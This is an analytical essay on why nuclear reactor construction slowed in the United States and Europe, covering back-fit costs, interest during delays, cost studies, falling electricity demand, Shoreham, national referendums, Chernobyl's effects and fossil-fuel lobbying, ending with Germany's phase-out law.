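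When a new requirement changed the cable routes in a half-built plant, the change was called a back-fit. Engineers redrew the routes, and workers tore out some of the pipes and supports already installed along the new ones. Other crews who needed the finished room waited on full pay. Builders documented the new work and inspectors checked it. The plant opened months late, and the utility paid interest during the delay on everything it had already spent.

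Delay also leads to more delay, because a plant that takes longer to build is exposed to more new rules. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a plant would take five years to build under fixed rules, but two new requirements arrive every year and each adds three months. Construction then takes ten years, because more requirements arrive during the extra years. In general, construction takes T₀/(1 − kd) years, where T₀ is the building time in years under fixed rules, k is the number of new requirements a year and d is the delay, in years, that each one causes. With three new requirements a year instead of two, the same plant takes twenty years, so a modest increase in the pace of rule-making can greatly lengthen construction.

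Interest then turns time into money. If a utility spreads its spending evenly over the years of construction, the bill on opening day is:

final cost = C × ((1 + r)^T − 1) / (rT)

Here C is the overnight cost, r is the yearly interest rate and T is the number of years. The utility spends C/T at the end of each year. The first payment accrues interest for T − 1 years and the last accrues none. Adding up the payments with their interest gives the formula.

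At 12 percent interest, a plant with an overnight cost of $1 billion costs about $1.27 billion if it takes 5 years to build and $2.01 billion if it takes 12. The extra $740 million is all interest. If the back-fits also raise the cost of labor and materials by half, the 12-year plant costs $3.02 billion, or 2.4 times as much as the 5-year plant without them.

A delay is most expensive at the end of construction, when the utility has already borrowed all the money for the plant. Stretching the 5-year schedule to 6 years adds about $82 million. Finishing in 5 years and then waiting a year for a license adds about $152 million, not counting staff wages. The licensing pause of 1979 and 1980 delayed plants at this stage.

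Some of this increase is inflation. If prices rise 7 percent a year while lenders charge 12 percent, the real interest rate is about 4.7 percent. In constant dollars, the plant then costs $1.10 billion after 5 years and $1.30 billion after 12, so the slow plant costs 19 percent more, not 58 percent. Utilities still had to raise the full amount in cash, and state regulators often did not let them charge customers for a plant until it was running.

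### What the cost studies found

Reactor costs were rising before most of the disputed rules existed. A federal report of March 1968, quoted in the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear Plant Costs*, put the increase over the previous twelve months at 15 to 20 percent. It gave several causes, including longer schedules and the cost of labor, materials and borrowing. Some of these applied to any kind of power plant.

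Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016) compiled the largest set of cost data, covering the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Earlier work had dealt almost entirely with the United States and France, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the institute, which favors nuclear power. Among American reactors begun from 1967 on, 48 opened before the accident at Three Mile Island, and costs rose by about 190 percent over that group. Another 51 were under construction at the time of the accident and opened later, at a median cost 2.8 times that of the earlier group.

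The accident must account for a good deal less than the full 2.8, although many people take that figure as the measure of its effect. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* cites this comparison to support its claim that applying new safety rules to half-built plants is the best-documented cause of rising American costs. But the two groups differ in more than the accident. Reactors still unfinished in 1979 had either started late or been built slowly, and both go with high costs. Costs in the earlier group had been rising by about 23 percent a year. If that trend had continued, a reactor begun three years later would have cost nearly twice as much without the accident. The study's comparison does not separate the accident's share from these other differences.

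In *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, Koomey, Hultman and Grubler object most to the study's use of overnight cost, which excludes interest, a large part of what a utility pays for a reactor. They also criticize Lovering and colleagues for not publishing their data. South Korea is the only country in the study where costs seem to have fallen in the modern era, they note, and its figures come from the country's own nuclear utility, without an independent audit. AI Impacts' estimate that American reactors would undercut coal at South Korean prices is open to a similar doubt. Eash-Gates and colleagues also find that independently verified costs from South Korea, China and Japan are largely missing.

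Koomey and his co-authors are right that nobody pays the overnight cost, but this objection does little to support their case. Back-fits raise costs partly by causing delay, and overnight cost leaves out the interest that builds up during a delay. Including interest would therefore make the estimated effect of the new rules larger. Koomey and his co-authors accept that the accident also raised costs through longer construction and more expensive financing, and deny only that it was the main reason for the industry's decline.

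Koomey and Hultman had included interest costs in their earlier paper, *A reactor-level analysis of busbar costs for US nuclear plants, 1970-2005* (2007). They calculated the busbar cost, which is the full cost of each unit of electricity as it leaves the plant, for 99 American reactors. They argued that some projections for the next generation of reactors were so far below what existing ones had typically cost that planners needed to justify the projections.

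The construction times in their data are also some of the best evidence for the ratchet. The fastest plants begun between 1966 and 1972 took about five years to build. The minimum rose sharply for plants begun in 1973, peaked for those begun in 1974, and then fell again. Koomey proposes that in 1979 the plants begun in 1973 and 1974 were far enough along that new requirements meant changing finished work, while later plants were still easier to alter. He calls the evidence for this suggestive but not conclusive. Weak demand alone would not obviously produce this pattern, since it gave utilities a reason to slow down the later plants too.

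#### Where the extra money went

To find out what the money was spent on, Eash-Gates and colleagues began with the overnight costs of 107 American plants. Costs more than doubled each time the country doubled its nuclear capacity. Engineers usually expect a design to get cheaper as builders repeat it, so the researchers looked separately at the four standard designs that American utilities had built most. Costs rose in all four, and in three of them the first plant was the cheapest.

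They then broke down the cost of a standard Westinghouse plant into 61 items and compared 1976 with 1987. Indirect costs accounted for 72 percent of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, such as engineering offices, site supervisors, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. Reactor hardware contributed much less. A government database of plant costs, last updated in 1988, listed several causes of the rise that are hard to separate. They included new safety rules, builders' hurried reactions to them, changing designs, too little engineering before construction, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low worker morale.

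The researchers looked more closely at the containment building. Its cost rose from 1976 to 1987 even though its design stayed the same, mainly because work slowed. The amount of steel crews installed per hour fell by 40 percent, and the amount of concrete by half. Productivity also fell in American construction as a whole, but it fell five to six times as fast on nuclear sites, with a sudden drop between 1979 and 1980.

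The timing of that drop suggests that the aftermath of the accident caused it, but the interviews suggest other causes too. Workers on nuclear sites were unproductive for 75 percent of their scheduled hours, mostly because they lacked materials or tools, too many crews shared a space, or schedules clashed. New rules can cause some of these problems, as the cable example shows, but a shortage of tools is more likely to be management's fault.

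Eash-Gates and colleagues attribute about 30 percent of the rise in the containment building's cost to safety staff and inspectors interfering with work on site. They attribute roughly another 30 percent to research and development, and the rest to worsening workforce performance, from causes such as poor morale. People misuse the first figure when they cite it as the share of nuclear cost growth due to regulation. It covers only the containment building, which made up 3 to 4 percent of a plant's cost, and the years 1976 to 2017, with four fifths of the increase coming after 1987. It also leaves out the indirect effects of safety rules, which the researchers could not separate from ordinary redesign or poor morale. Regulation clearly contributed to cost growth, but the study does not give its share for the 1970s and 1980s.

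#### Did local politics raise costs?

If opposition made reactors expensive, they should have cost more where opposition was stronger. Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, tested this by comparing 116 coal plants and 111 nuclear plants across American states. Most were begun in the 1960s and 1970s, and he allowed for differences such as plant size, local incomes and starting date. He had no direct measure of local opposition, so he used measures of how liberal a state's policies and citizens were, and a 1973 survey asking whether the government spent too little on the environment.

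Benson found that a nuclear plant cost about 20 percent more and took about 8 percent longer to build in a state whose policies were more liberal by one standard deviation. He found no statistically significant effect for coal plants. He suggests that state politics affected nuclear plants through delays and demands for more cautious designs. His example is Diablo Canyon in California, where protests and state agencies' involvement accompanied a delay of about a decade.

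The contrast with coal is weaker than it looks. Benson's estimate of how liberal states affected the cost of coal plants is so imprecise that the true effect could be anything from a 16 percent fall to a 27 percent rise. That range includes the effect he found for nuclear plants, so his data cannot rule out that liberal states made both kinds of plant more expensive. His coal plants had also all opened before 1978, while many of the nuclear plants were still being built in the 1980s.

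Even if the 20 percent is right, it is small next to costs that almost tripled within a few years. It does not show how much regulation mattered overall, because the NRC's rules applied in every state and a comparison between states cannot measure their effect.

### Slower demand, expensive money and bad management

The rival explanation is that utilities stopped ordering reactors because they no longer needed them and could not afford them. GAO's *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980) listed five reasons for the cancellations and delays, beginning with slower growth in demand since 1974 and the difficulty of raising money. The other three were slow and uncoordinated regulation, doubts about the future of nuclear power, and problems on building sites.

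From about 1960 until the early 1970s, demand for electricity grew by about 7 percent a year. After the oil shocks it grew by about 3 percent. Over a decade, demand almost doubles at the first rate but grows by only a third at the second. A utility that planned ten years ahead for 7 percent growth and got 3 percent would end up with almost 50 percent more capacity than it needed.

Utilities usually aim to have 15 to 20 percent more capacity than customers need at peak demand. According to Koomey's figures, this margin was 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, and it stayed between 30 and 41 percent until 1984. Many utilities kept building because they expected rapid growth in demand to return. Meanwhile, interest rates climbed to about 20 percent between 1979 and 1981, which made even well-run ten-year projects hard to finance.

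Many projects were poorly run. Some builders started work with as little as 10 percent of the design complete. The Washington Public Power Supply System tried to build five plants on three sites with three different reactor designs, and ended in the second-largest municipal bond default in American history. Forbes later called the industry's collapse "the largest managerial disaster in business history", a line Grunwald (2009) quotes with approval in *Three Mile Island at 30*. The plants that opened also ran poorly. Through most of the 1980s American reactors produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have produced at full power, compared with 90 percent by 2002. Because the plants were expensive to build, running them so far below capacity made their electricity very expensive.

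Slower growth in electricity demand explains when orders collapsed better than regulation does. Orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975, just as spare generating capacity appeared and four years before the Three Mile Island accident. Safety rules had been tightening for years, yet utilities placed a record number of orders in 1973, after the Calvert Cliffs ruling. No new rule in 1975 could account for so sudden a drop.

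But weak demand does not explain why utilities cancelled over 100 nuclear units between 1972 and 1983, more than twice the number of coal units. Coal plants faced the same weak demand and the same lenders. Reactors were bound to suffer more because they were larger and slower to build, but they had become slower and more expensive partly because of back-fits. In Wisconsin, state regulators refused to certify the Tyrone nuclear plant both because demand was growing too slowly and because the public opposed it, according to Power Magazine's *A Brief History of Abandoned U.S. Nuclear Projects*. They then told the utility to study a coal plant instead.

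Poberejsky and Gex attribute more of the decline to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They point out that between 1980 and 1984 utilities abandoned 32 reactors already under construction, compared with 3 before the accident. Abandoning a half-built plant is a far more drastic step than cancelling an order, so this is a real change. They also use a method called synthetic control, comparing the United States with a weighted mix of other countries whose nuclear building had followed a similar path before the accident. They conclude that without the accident the country could have had about 200 more reactors today.

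That estimate assumes the earlier similarity would have continued, which was unlikely because reactors are built years after utilities order them. In 1979 American builders were still working through orders from the early 1970s, so construction could look healthy even with no new orders coming in. The Three Mile Island accident also happened in the same year as the second oil shock and a rise in interest rates toward their peak. Any of the three could push a utility to abandon a half-built plant, and comparing the years before and after 1979 cannot separate their effects.

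Koomey separates the effect of the accident and the new rules on plants under construction from their effect on new orders, though people often treat the two as one question. The accident and the rules plainly hurt those plants, but it is much more doubtful that utilities would have ordered more reactors in the 1980s without them, because so much spare capacity already existed. His argument is the stronger one for that decade. In 1984 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, described nuclear power as an option that "no electric utility would seriously consider".

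It is harder to dismiss the rules as a cause in the years after the spare capacity ran out. Utilities remembered what the last reactors had cost and had reason to expect the rules to change again during construction. A 1978 law had also opened electricity generation to independent companies, whose owners bore the risk of overruns that utilities had passed on to their customers. The law cannot explain why reactor orders stopped, because independent companies' output was still falling in 1979, but the growth of that output to almost 400 billion kilowatt-hours in 1995 helps explain why orders did not resume.

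On this evidence, weak demand and expensive borrowing stopped the orders, and regulation and bad management then made reactors too expensive for utilities to return to. It is unknown how many reactors looser rules would have saved. They would probably have saved some, since some of the abandoned half-built plants could have been finished, but far fewer than the forecasts of the early 1970s implied.

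### Shoreham

At Shoreham, on the north shore of Long Island, New York, local opposition defeated a finished reactor. The Long Island Lighting Company announced the plant in the 1960s at an estimated cost of under $100 million. By its completion in the mid-1980s, it had cost more than $5 billion. Back-fits and poor management both contributed to the increase, and customers facing higher bills had little sympathy left for the company.

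Opponents had fought the plant in licensing hearings since the early 1970s, without success. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required emergency plans that depended on local police and officials, which gave opponents a more effective way to fight the plant. Long Island has few roads out, and most lead west toward New York City. In February 1983 the legislature of Suffolk County, where the plant stood, decided that no plan could get people out safely and refused to take part in one. Governor Mario Cuomo backed the county. The company wrote its own plan, with its employees directing traffic, but a state court ruled that the company had no authority to do this.

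In 1985 the NRC allowed the company to test the reactor at low power. Two years later it changed its rules so that local governments could no longer block a license merely by refusing to plan. By then the company was in deep financial trouble. In February 1989 it agreed to sell the plant to the state for one dollar and never run it, in return for higher electricity rates. The NRC granted the full-power license that April anyway. According to the Energy Information Administration, the reactor shut down two months later and never restarted.

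Neither weak demand nor construction cost can explain the plant's abandonment. The construction money had already been spent, and the plant's fuel would have been cheap compared with the oil that Long Island's power stations were burning. Opponents would argue that the roads could not have handled an evacuation, and no accident has tested that claim. Whether or not they were right, a county and a governor blocked a plant that the federal regulator was ready to license.

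Few opponents elsewhere had that much power. Massachusetts tried the same tactic against Seabrook, a plant just across the border in New Hampshire, by refusing to plan for evacuating its own towns. Seabrook's cost overruns drove its main owner into bankruptcy. But New Hampshire's government supported the plant, and in March 1990 the NRC licensed it to run at full power.

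## Referendums, Chernobyl and the countries that kept building, 1976–2000

American utilities stopped ordering reactors without any national vote on nuclear power. In Western Europe, voters and parliaments often decided the question. Austria was the first country there to reject nuclear power, almost five months before the Three Mile Island accident.

### Austria's finished plant

Austria planned six nuclear plants and completed one. Construction at Zwentendorf, on the Danube 35 kilometres west of Vienna, ran from 1970 to 1978 and cost 8 billion schillings, according to the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. The plant could produce about 700 megawatts. By the summer of 1978 it had every permit it needed, according to *Austria's 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998), an account by the Austrian anti-nuclear group PLAGE.

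The conservative People's Party withdrew its support in 1977, according to hdgö's *Preventing the Nuclear Power Plant*, an audio guide from Austria's museum of contemporary history. In June 1978 the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, agreed to a referendum. On November 5, Austrians voted on whether a bill allowing the plant to start should become law, and 50.5 percent voted no, a margin of about 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. According to Nuclear Monitor's *The unique features about Austria 1978 Referendum on Nuclear Power* (1998), this was the world's first binding national referendum on nuclear energy. In December parliament banned generating electricity from nuclear fission.

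PLAGE recalls that the strongest argument for a yes vote was the money already spent, but that money was gone whichever way Austrians voted. A better argument was that a finished reactor is cheap to run, so a no vote meant giving up decades of low-cost electricity. Opponents needed to believe that the risk of an accident and the burden of the waste outweighed that benefit.

Austrians narrowly voted against nuclear power in 1978, but it is not clear that most voters opposed it. Chancellor Bruno Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of reactors. The margin was so small that their votes may have decided the outcome. The result surprised Austrian politicians, according to *The Austrian nuclear power referendum* (1980), a study from the polling company GfK. Kreisky stayed in office and won a larger majority the following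 May.

The owners kept the Zwentendorf plant in working order for years in case Austrians changed their minds. In March 1985 they agreed to liquidate the company, by which time the total cost had reached 14 billion schillings, according to *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's website. A coal-fired station of about the same size opened nearby, at Dürnrohr, in 1987. Hydropower, gas and imports met most of the remaining demand, though in 1984 protesters also stopped a large dam on the Danube at Hainburg. The nuclear question had split the country in half in 1978, but it was settled by 1999, when parliament wrote the ban into the constitution. The plant now generates some solar power and hosts film crews and fashion shows, according to The Local's *Why is Austria so anti nuclear power?* (2021).

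### Sweden voted for a phase-out and doubled its reactors

In Sweden's 1976 election, the Centre Party campaigned against nuclear power, and the issue helped to end 44 years of almost unbroken Social Democratic rule. The new coalition split two years later over whether to load fuel into new reactors.

Sweden's Social Democrats had opposed a referendum on nuclear power, but they reversed their position within days of the Three Mile Island accident, with an election six months away. The political scientist Daniel Nohrstedt concluded that Sweden would not have held the vote without the accident, and that short-term party interests drove the decision more than any change of belief about nuclear safety (cited in Csereklyei, 2013, *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*).

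On March 23, 1980, Swedish voters chose among three options, none of which allowed more than the twelve reactors already running, finished or under construction.

- **Line 1** (18.9 percent): finish and use the twelve reactors, then phase them out as the need for electricity allowed.
- **Line 2** (39.1 percent): the same, with more energy saving and public ownership of large power plants.
- **Line 3** (38.7 percent): finish no more reactors, and close the six in operation within ten years.

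Sweden's parliament read the 1980 referendum as a mandate to close all twelve reactors by 2010. But the country first finished the six that were not yet running, the last of them in 1985, which doubled the number in operation within five years of the vote. The twelve reactors and the country's dams together supplied nearly all its electricity, so Sweden did not need to build replacements. It closed one reactor in 1999 and another in 2005, and the other ten were still running in 2010.

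The Chernobyl accident did little to speed this up, although Sweden received heavy fallout. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic, 2023) compared Swedish municipalities by how much radioactive caesium had settled on their soil. Voters in more contaminated municipalities were more likely to vote for the Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988, even after allowing for local opinion on nuclear power before the accident. Rain largely determined where the caesium fell, so this is good evidence that the accident itself changed votes. Even so, in 1991 parliament dropped a plan to close two reactors in the mid-1990s.

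### Denmark, Italy and Switzerland

Denmark never ordered a reactor. Its utilities and government had expected to build several, but a campaign that began in 1974 persuaded ministers to keep postponing the decision, usually on the ground that the waste problem was unsolved. In March 1985, without a referendum, the opposition parties in parliament outvoted the minority government and passed a resolution that public energy planning should exclude nuclear power.

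Denmark burned coal instead of building reactors. After the oil shocks of the 1970s, its utilities converted their oil-fired power stations to coal, which supplied about 90 percent of the country's electricity by 1990. Wind supplied only about 2 percent in 1990 and about 12 percent in 2000. The utilities would have burned a good deal of coal even with reactors, because the first could hardly have opened before the mid-1980s. From then on, they burned more coal each year than they would have with reactors.

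Italy voted in November 1987, eighteen months after Chernobyl. Italian referendums of this kind can only repeal laws, so voters decided whether to repeal three provisions rather than whether Italy should have nuclear power. The provisions let the government choose a site against local wishes, paid towns that accepted nuclear or coal plants, and allowed the state utility, Enel, to take part in nuclear projects abroad. Between 72 and 81 percent voted for repeal on each question.

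None of these votes required the government to close a plant, but it stopped construction at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, and announced a five-year moratorium on new plants. By 1990, before the moratorium was due to end, it had ordered the permanent closure of Italy's remaining reactors. Enel built an oil and gas station at Montalto instead. Existing reactors had supplied less than 5 percent of Italy's electricity, so the larger loss was the reactors it had planned. Oil, gas and imported electricity, much of it from French reactors, filled that gap.

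Switzerland adopted something closer to what people usually mean by a pause. In September 1990, 54.5 percent of voters approved a ten-year ban on new reactors, and on the same day voters rejected a phase-out of the existing ones. The ban expired in 2000 as planned, and in 2003 voters refused to extend it, but utilities did not apply to build new reactors until 2008. The exit condition, a fixed date, ended the legal moratorium on time, but the halt continued in practice.

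### Why France built, and why it stopped

French voters never had a say in their country's nuclear program. In March 1974, a few months after oil prices had quadrupled, Prime Minister Pierre Messmer announced that France would start building 13 large reactors within two years. The country had little oil or gas, and its coal was running out. His government relied on a commission of officials, engineers and industrialists, and did not ask parliament to vote on the program.

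Tens of thousands of people marched in July 1977 against a fast breeder reactor at Creys-Malville, near Lyon, and a police grenade killed one of them. But French opponents had few of the means that American opponents used. The Calvert Cliffs ruling had required the American regulator to examine environmental questions at a hearing on every reactor, while a French public inquiry only advised the government, and courts seldom overruled the result. The state owned the utility, EDF, which bought nearly identical reactors in series from a single manufacturer. That left less room for back-fits, and Csereklyei cites the small number of suppliers as one reason French costs stayed low. The Communist Party and the largest trade union in the industry also supported the reactors.

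Protest did sometimes work. Residents of Plogoff in Brittany fought the police for weeks in 1980 over a planned plant, and François Mitterrand cancelled it after winning the presidency in 1981. His government briefly suspended several other projects, then resumed most of them.

EDF connected 58 of these reactors to the grid between 1977 and 1999, and nuclear power has supplied around 75 percent of French electricity since the 1990s, according to Penney. But EDF started work on the last one in 1991. The plan had assumed that demand would keep growing as it had in the 1960s, and it did not. By the mid-1980s nuclear power already supplied 65 to 70 percent of the country's electricity, and EDF sometimes had to reduce its reactors' output because demand was too low. EDF found some extra customers by promoting electric heating and exporting to neighbors such as Italy, but after that it had no reason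 to order more reactors.

South Korea, which also had little fuel of its own, opened its first reactor in 1978 and had 16 by 2000, which supplied about 40 percent of its electricity. A state utility built them, increasingly to a standard design. The program began under military governments but continued after the country became a democracy in 1987, one year after Chernobyl.

### Did Chernobyl stop the building?

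The number of operating reactors worldwide stopped rising quickly soon after the Chernobyl accident. The economists Makarin, Qian and Wang compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after 1986 in the 34 countries that had ever run a nuclear plant. In the average country, growth slowed by 0.3 reactors a year, or by 0.6 to 0.7 when they allowed for national income or earlier trends.

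Growth slowed by 0.7 to 1.2 reactors a year in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors, and by 0 to 0.3 in the other 19. The panel leaves out Austria and Denmark because neither ever ran a nuclear power plant, so it misses two clear cases of democracies that rejected nuclear power before Chernobyl.

The weakness of this evidence is that it counts reactors when they open, and the decision to build a reactor that opened in 1986 had usually been made more than ten years earlier. *The Unseen Fallout* (2024), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues from the American numbers that Three Mile Island had very little effect on construction and that Chernobyl ended it. But American utilities had ordered no reactors since 1978, and according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the USA*, nobody started building a new reactor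 there between 1977 and 2013.

The number of operating reactors was bound to level off once the old orders ran out. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy and Climate Change Mitigation* (2025) dates the busiest period of American reactor startups to 1973–1987, when 87 units began operating. Chernobyl cannot have caused the collapse in orders, which happened twelve years before the accident, though it might help to explain why nobody ordered reactors in the 1990s.

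Construction starts are a better measure because they are closer to the decision to build. Csereklyei analyzed starts in 31 countries from 1965 to 2009, allowing for energy use and how much each country had been building the year before. Starts were already weakening worldwide in 1976 and 1977. Three Mile Island had a large effect in the United States but no significant effect worldwide, while Chernobyl had a significant effect worldwide but not in the United States. Converted from logarithms, Csereklyei's estimates imply that Chernobyl cut the capacity started each year by about 56 percent, or 42 percent if starts were already on a steady downward trend.

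These numbers are rough. Most countries started no reactors in most years, which makes percentages unreliable. Csereklyei also ran 30,504 regressions for each country, with different assumptions about how long the effects of accidents lasted, and kept the one that fitted best. That procedure can find effects where there are none. One result, which Csereklyei rejects, was that a 1969 accident at a small Swiss reactor held back construction in China for decades. The large American effect of Three Mile Island is also hard to separate from the industry's other problems after 1978.

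The same problem arises in France, where Csereklyei's method attributes a large and lasting fall in reactor construction to Chernobyl. Csereklyei suspects that surplus capacity explains the fall better. The French slowdown also contributes to the estimate by Makarin and colleagues, since France was a democracy with 43 reactors in 1985.

Some of the effect is probably real. Italy stopped half-built reactors after Chernobyl, and Finland put off a new one. The share of Finns with a positive view of nuclear power fell from 35 to 22 percent after the accident. An earlier version of the same research, *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment* (Qian 2023), also reports longer construction delays in democracies, which could reduce openings immediately.

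### Fossil-fuel money in Congress and the press

Makarin and colleagues looked for signs that the interests of those who stood to gain, and not just fear, helped stop reactors. They started with the United States Congress.

They matched campaign donations made by 381 fossil-fuel companies between 1979 and 2014 to how members of Congress voted on nuclear bills. They compared each member only with their own record over time, so that a lasting dislike of nuclear power would not distort the result. Before Chernobyl, members who received more fossil-fuel money were less likely to vote against nuclear power and more likely to be absent, but afterwards they were more likely to vote against it. The change was concentrated in close votes, where between 40 and 60 percent of members voted yes.

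Donations rose too. Compared with other companies, fossil-fuel companies gave about 40 percent more in the 1986 election cycle and 49 percent more over the following decade. Both estimates meet only the loosest conventional threshold for statistical significance. In 1986 the increase came from more companies donating, with no clear rise in the size of their gifts. The difference between fossil-fuel and other companies disappeared in the 2000s, then grew to about 145 percent after Fukushima.

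Oil prices also collapsed in 1986, after Saudi Arabia sharply raised its output, so oil companies had good reasons unrelated to nuclear power to want friends in Congress. Comparing them with companies in other industries does not separate the effect of Chernobyl from that of the price collapse, which hit only the oil companies. The price collapse is a less likely explanation for the change in voting, but donations that changed members' views would look the same in the data as donations to members whose views were already changing.

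Makarin and colleagues collected the three largest daily newspapers in each state from October 1985 to July 1986 and used ChatGPT to classify articles about nuclear energy as positive, negative or neutral. After the accident, fossil-fuel companies did not buy more advertising, but newspapers that already depended more on fossil-fuel advertising published more anti-nuclear articles. The economists estimated that doubling the fossil-fuel share of advertising was associated with over 20 percent more such articles.

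One explanation is that editors were protecting their advertising revenue. Another is that newspapers with many oil and coal advertisements were often in oil and coal regions, where readers had their own reasons to welcome bad news about a competitor. The data do not distinguish between these explanations, and neither requires anyone to have ordered the coverage.

### Miners' MPs in Britain

The British case is clearer because the connection between politician and interest group was public. Unions officially sponsored some Labour members of parliament. Coal miners had lost a year-long strike in 1985, and every reactor threatened their jobs. Margaret Thatcher's government saw nuclear power as a way to depend on them less.

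Makarin and colleagues used software to classify parliamentary speeches from 1983 to 1989. After Chernobyl, MPs sponsored by mining unions each gave on average 0.13 more anti-nuclear speeches a month than other MPs, a large difference given that the average for all MPs was 0.02. MPs sponsored by other unions showed no such change. The miners' MPs did not start talking more about hospitals, clean water or nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that the accident had simply made them more worried about safety. Most of the increase came after the first shock had passed, starting in the months before the 1987 general election.

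This shows that an interest group used the accident, but not that it stopped any reactors. Parliament rarely voted on nuclear power, and the government approved a new reactor at Sizewell, on the east coast, in March 1987. The attempt to privatize the electricity industry stopped the next three. When ministers tried to sell the nuclear plants in 1989, investors would not accept the costs. The government withdrew the plants from the sale and declared a moratorium on new ones until a review in 1994, which rejected public funding for them. Costs had a good deal more to do with Britain's halt than the miners' opposition did.

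### Older reactors and 318 million years of life

Fewer new reactors meant that old ones ran longer. After Chernobyl, the average age of reactors rose by 3.75 years more in democracies than elsewhere. Makarin and colleagues used a database of nuclear incidents from 1950 to 2014 to estimate how the risk of an incident varies with a reactor's age and design, then used the result to predict the risk from each country's reactors. Relative to other countries, predicted risk in democracies rose by about a quarter of the average level.

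The finding covers predicted incidents, nearly all far smaller than a meltdown, and leaves out improvements in how companies run old plants. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors fell from several per reactor each year in the early 1980s to fewer than one by 2000, even as the reactors aged. The first reactor of the newer, safer type opened in 1996, so most reactors that countries might have built in the decade after Chernobyl would have been of the older type.

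The estimate of lives lost to air pollution comes from multiplying two numbers. The first is the number of missing reactors:

0.301 fewer reactors a year × 34 countries × 38 years ≈ 389

These are the reactors that would have been built if the pre-1986 pace of construction had continued until 2024. Nobody forecast them, although Reason's *Nuclear Power Saves Lives* (2025) says people "had projected" them before the accident.

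The second number is the years of life gained from one plant. Using satellite measurements from 2001 to 2020, Makarin and colleagues found that the haze over the nearest city fell by more than 15 percent after a nuclear plant opened. They estimated the change in fine particles from the haze, and the change in life expectancy from the particles, using an index from the University of Chicago. The gain was 816,058 years of life per plant. Multiplying by the 389 missing reactors gives roughly 318 million years worldwide. The same method gives 141 million for the United States, which is missing 173 reactors, and 33 million for Britain, which is missing 40.

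Makarin and colleagues label the July 2024 draft preliminary. They warn against taking the total literally, mainly because the pollution data begin fifteen years after Chernobyl. The estimate is too high if reactors have become larger since the 1980s, because each one now replaces more coal, and too low if growing demand means a new reactor now replaces less fossil fuel than it would have then.

A more basic problem is that the satellite estimate is for a plant, which counts as open when its first reactor starts, while the 389 are reactors. Many plants have more than one. The draft mentions 61 nuclear plants in the United States, which then had about 100 reactors, or 1.6 per plant. Dividing by 1.6 reduces 318 million to about 200 million. Also excluding the American reactors, because their orders collapsed long before 1986, leaves about 110 million. Both corrections are crude, and the second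 combines American and worldwide figures that came from separate calculations.

Marginal Revolution also considers the Chicago index somewhat high, but accepts that the missing reactors led to many more deaths than the accident. That still seems likely if Chernobyl did stop a substantial number of reactors outside the United States. Scientific American puts the accident's toll at tens of thousands of cancers over 80 years, and even a tenth of 110 million years of life would be a far larger loss.

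Nobody can estimate with any confidence how much harm accidents at the extra reactors would have done. If 389 reactors had opened evenly over 38 years, they would have run for about 7,400 reactor-years by 2024. The draft gives a calculated risk for older designs of 1,000 damaged cores per 100 million reactor-years, which implies a 7 percent chance of one such accident. But five large power reactors have melted down in about 20,000 reactor-years, and at that rate the extra reactors would have had about two meltdowns. The harm would depend on whether those meltdowns resembled Three Mile Island or Chernobyl.

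### What interest groups add to public fear

Fear and nuclear policy were only loosely connected, contrary to the popular account that fear after an accident stopped reactors. Swedes in contaminated towns voted for the Greens, but Sweden kept its reactors. Csereklyei found no relationship between how long a country's reactor building slumped and how far its capital was from Chernobyl. The Kennan Institute, a research center on Russia and its neighbors, notes that countries closer to the site seem less affected by the memory of the disaster. Ukraine imposed a moratorium on new reactors in 1990 but lifted it three years later, when it was short of electricity. Nuclear power now supplies more than half of the electricity Ukraine generates.

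Makarin and colleagues suggest that the same fear had such different results in large part because organized interests spent money and gave speeches while the public was alarmed, and continued after it had lost interest. In the earlier version of the research, Qian reports that the slowdown in democracies was greater where fossil-fuel reserves were large, as this theory predicts.

We would expect the same pattern without any lobbying, because a country with plenty of coal or gas can do without reactors more easily than a country with little of either. France, Japan and South Korea had little fuel of their own and kept building after Chernobyl. Separating the two explanations would require countries with large reserves and weak fossil-fuel lobbies, and there are few of those.

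The coal industry did not have to pay for all of its support. Benson notes that many leading environmentalists of the 1970s openly preferred coal to nuclear power, at least as a "bridge fuel" until something better came along. In Denmark, where utilities imported all their coal, the campaign against reactors still won, and the country burned coal instead.

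## Germany and Japan before and after Fukushima, 2000–2023

West Germany's opponents of nuclear power had a harder task than Denmark's because their country already had reactors running. They won after almost fifty years, and the last stage began as a three-month moratorium after the Fukushima accident. That is why critics of an AI pause, including the AI researcher Matthew Barnett, cite the German closures as a warning. Japan also shut down all its reactors after the accident, but without a law requiring it, and has since restarted some of them.

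### Wyhl and the first phase-out law

In the early 1970s the state of Baden-Württemberg chose Wyhl, a village on the upper Rhine, as the site for a nuclear plant. In January 1975, 55 percent of the villagers voted to sell the land. Work began a month later, and the next day people from the surrounding area occupied the site. Police removed them, but some 28,000 people then came to a rally, and many broke through the fence and stayed for most of the year. The courts finally upheld the permit in 1982. By then demand for electricity was growing more slowly than planners had expected, and the state government let the project lapse.

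Protesters copied the occupation elsewhere, and in 1980 part of the movement founded the Greens, a party that entered the federal parliament in 1983. The German movement now had a permanent party that could demand the closure of reactors as a condition of joining a coalition, whereas Austrian and Swedish opponents had mainly had one referendum each. The Greens made this demand in 1998, when they formed a government with the Social Democrats.

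The Greens wanted to close the reactors quickly, and the utilities threatened to sue for compensation. The two sides settled in June 2000. The law that followed in April 2002 banned new commercial reactors and let each existing one produce a fixed amount of electricity, enough for a total life of about 32 years. Owners could transfer unused allowances from older plants to newer ones. The last reactor would have closed in about 2021.

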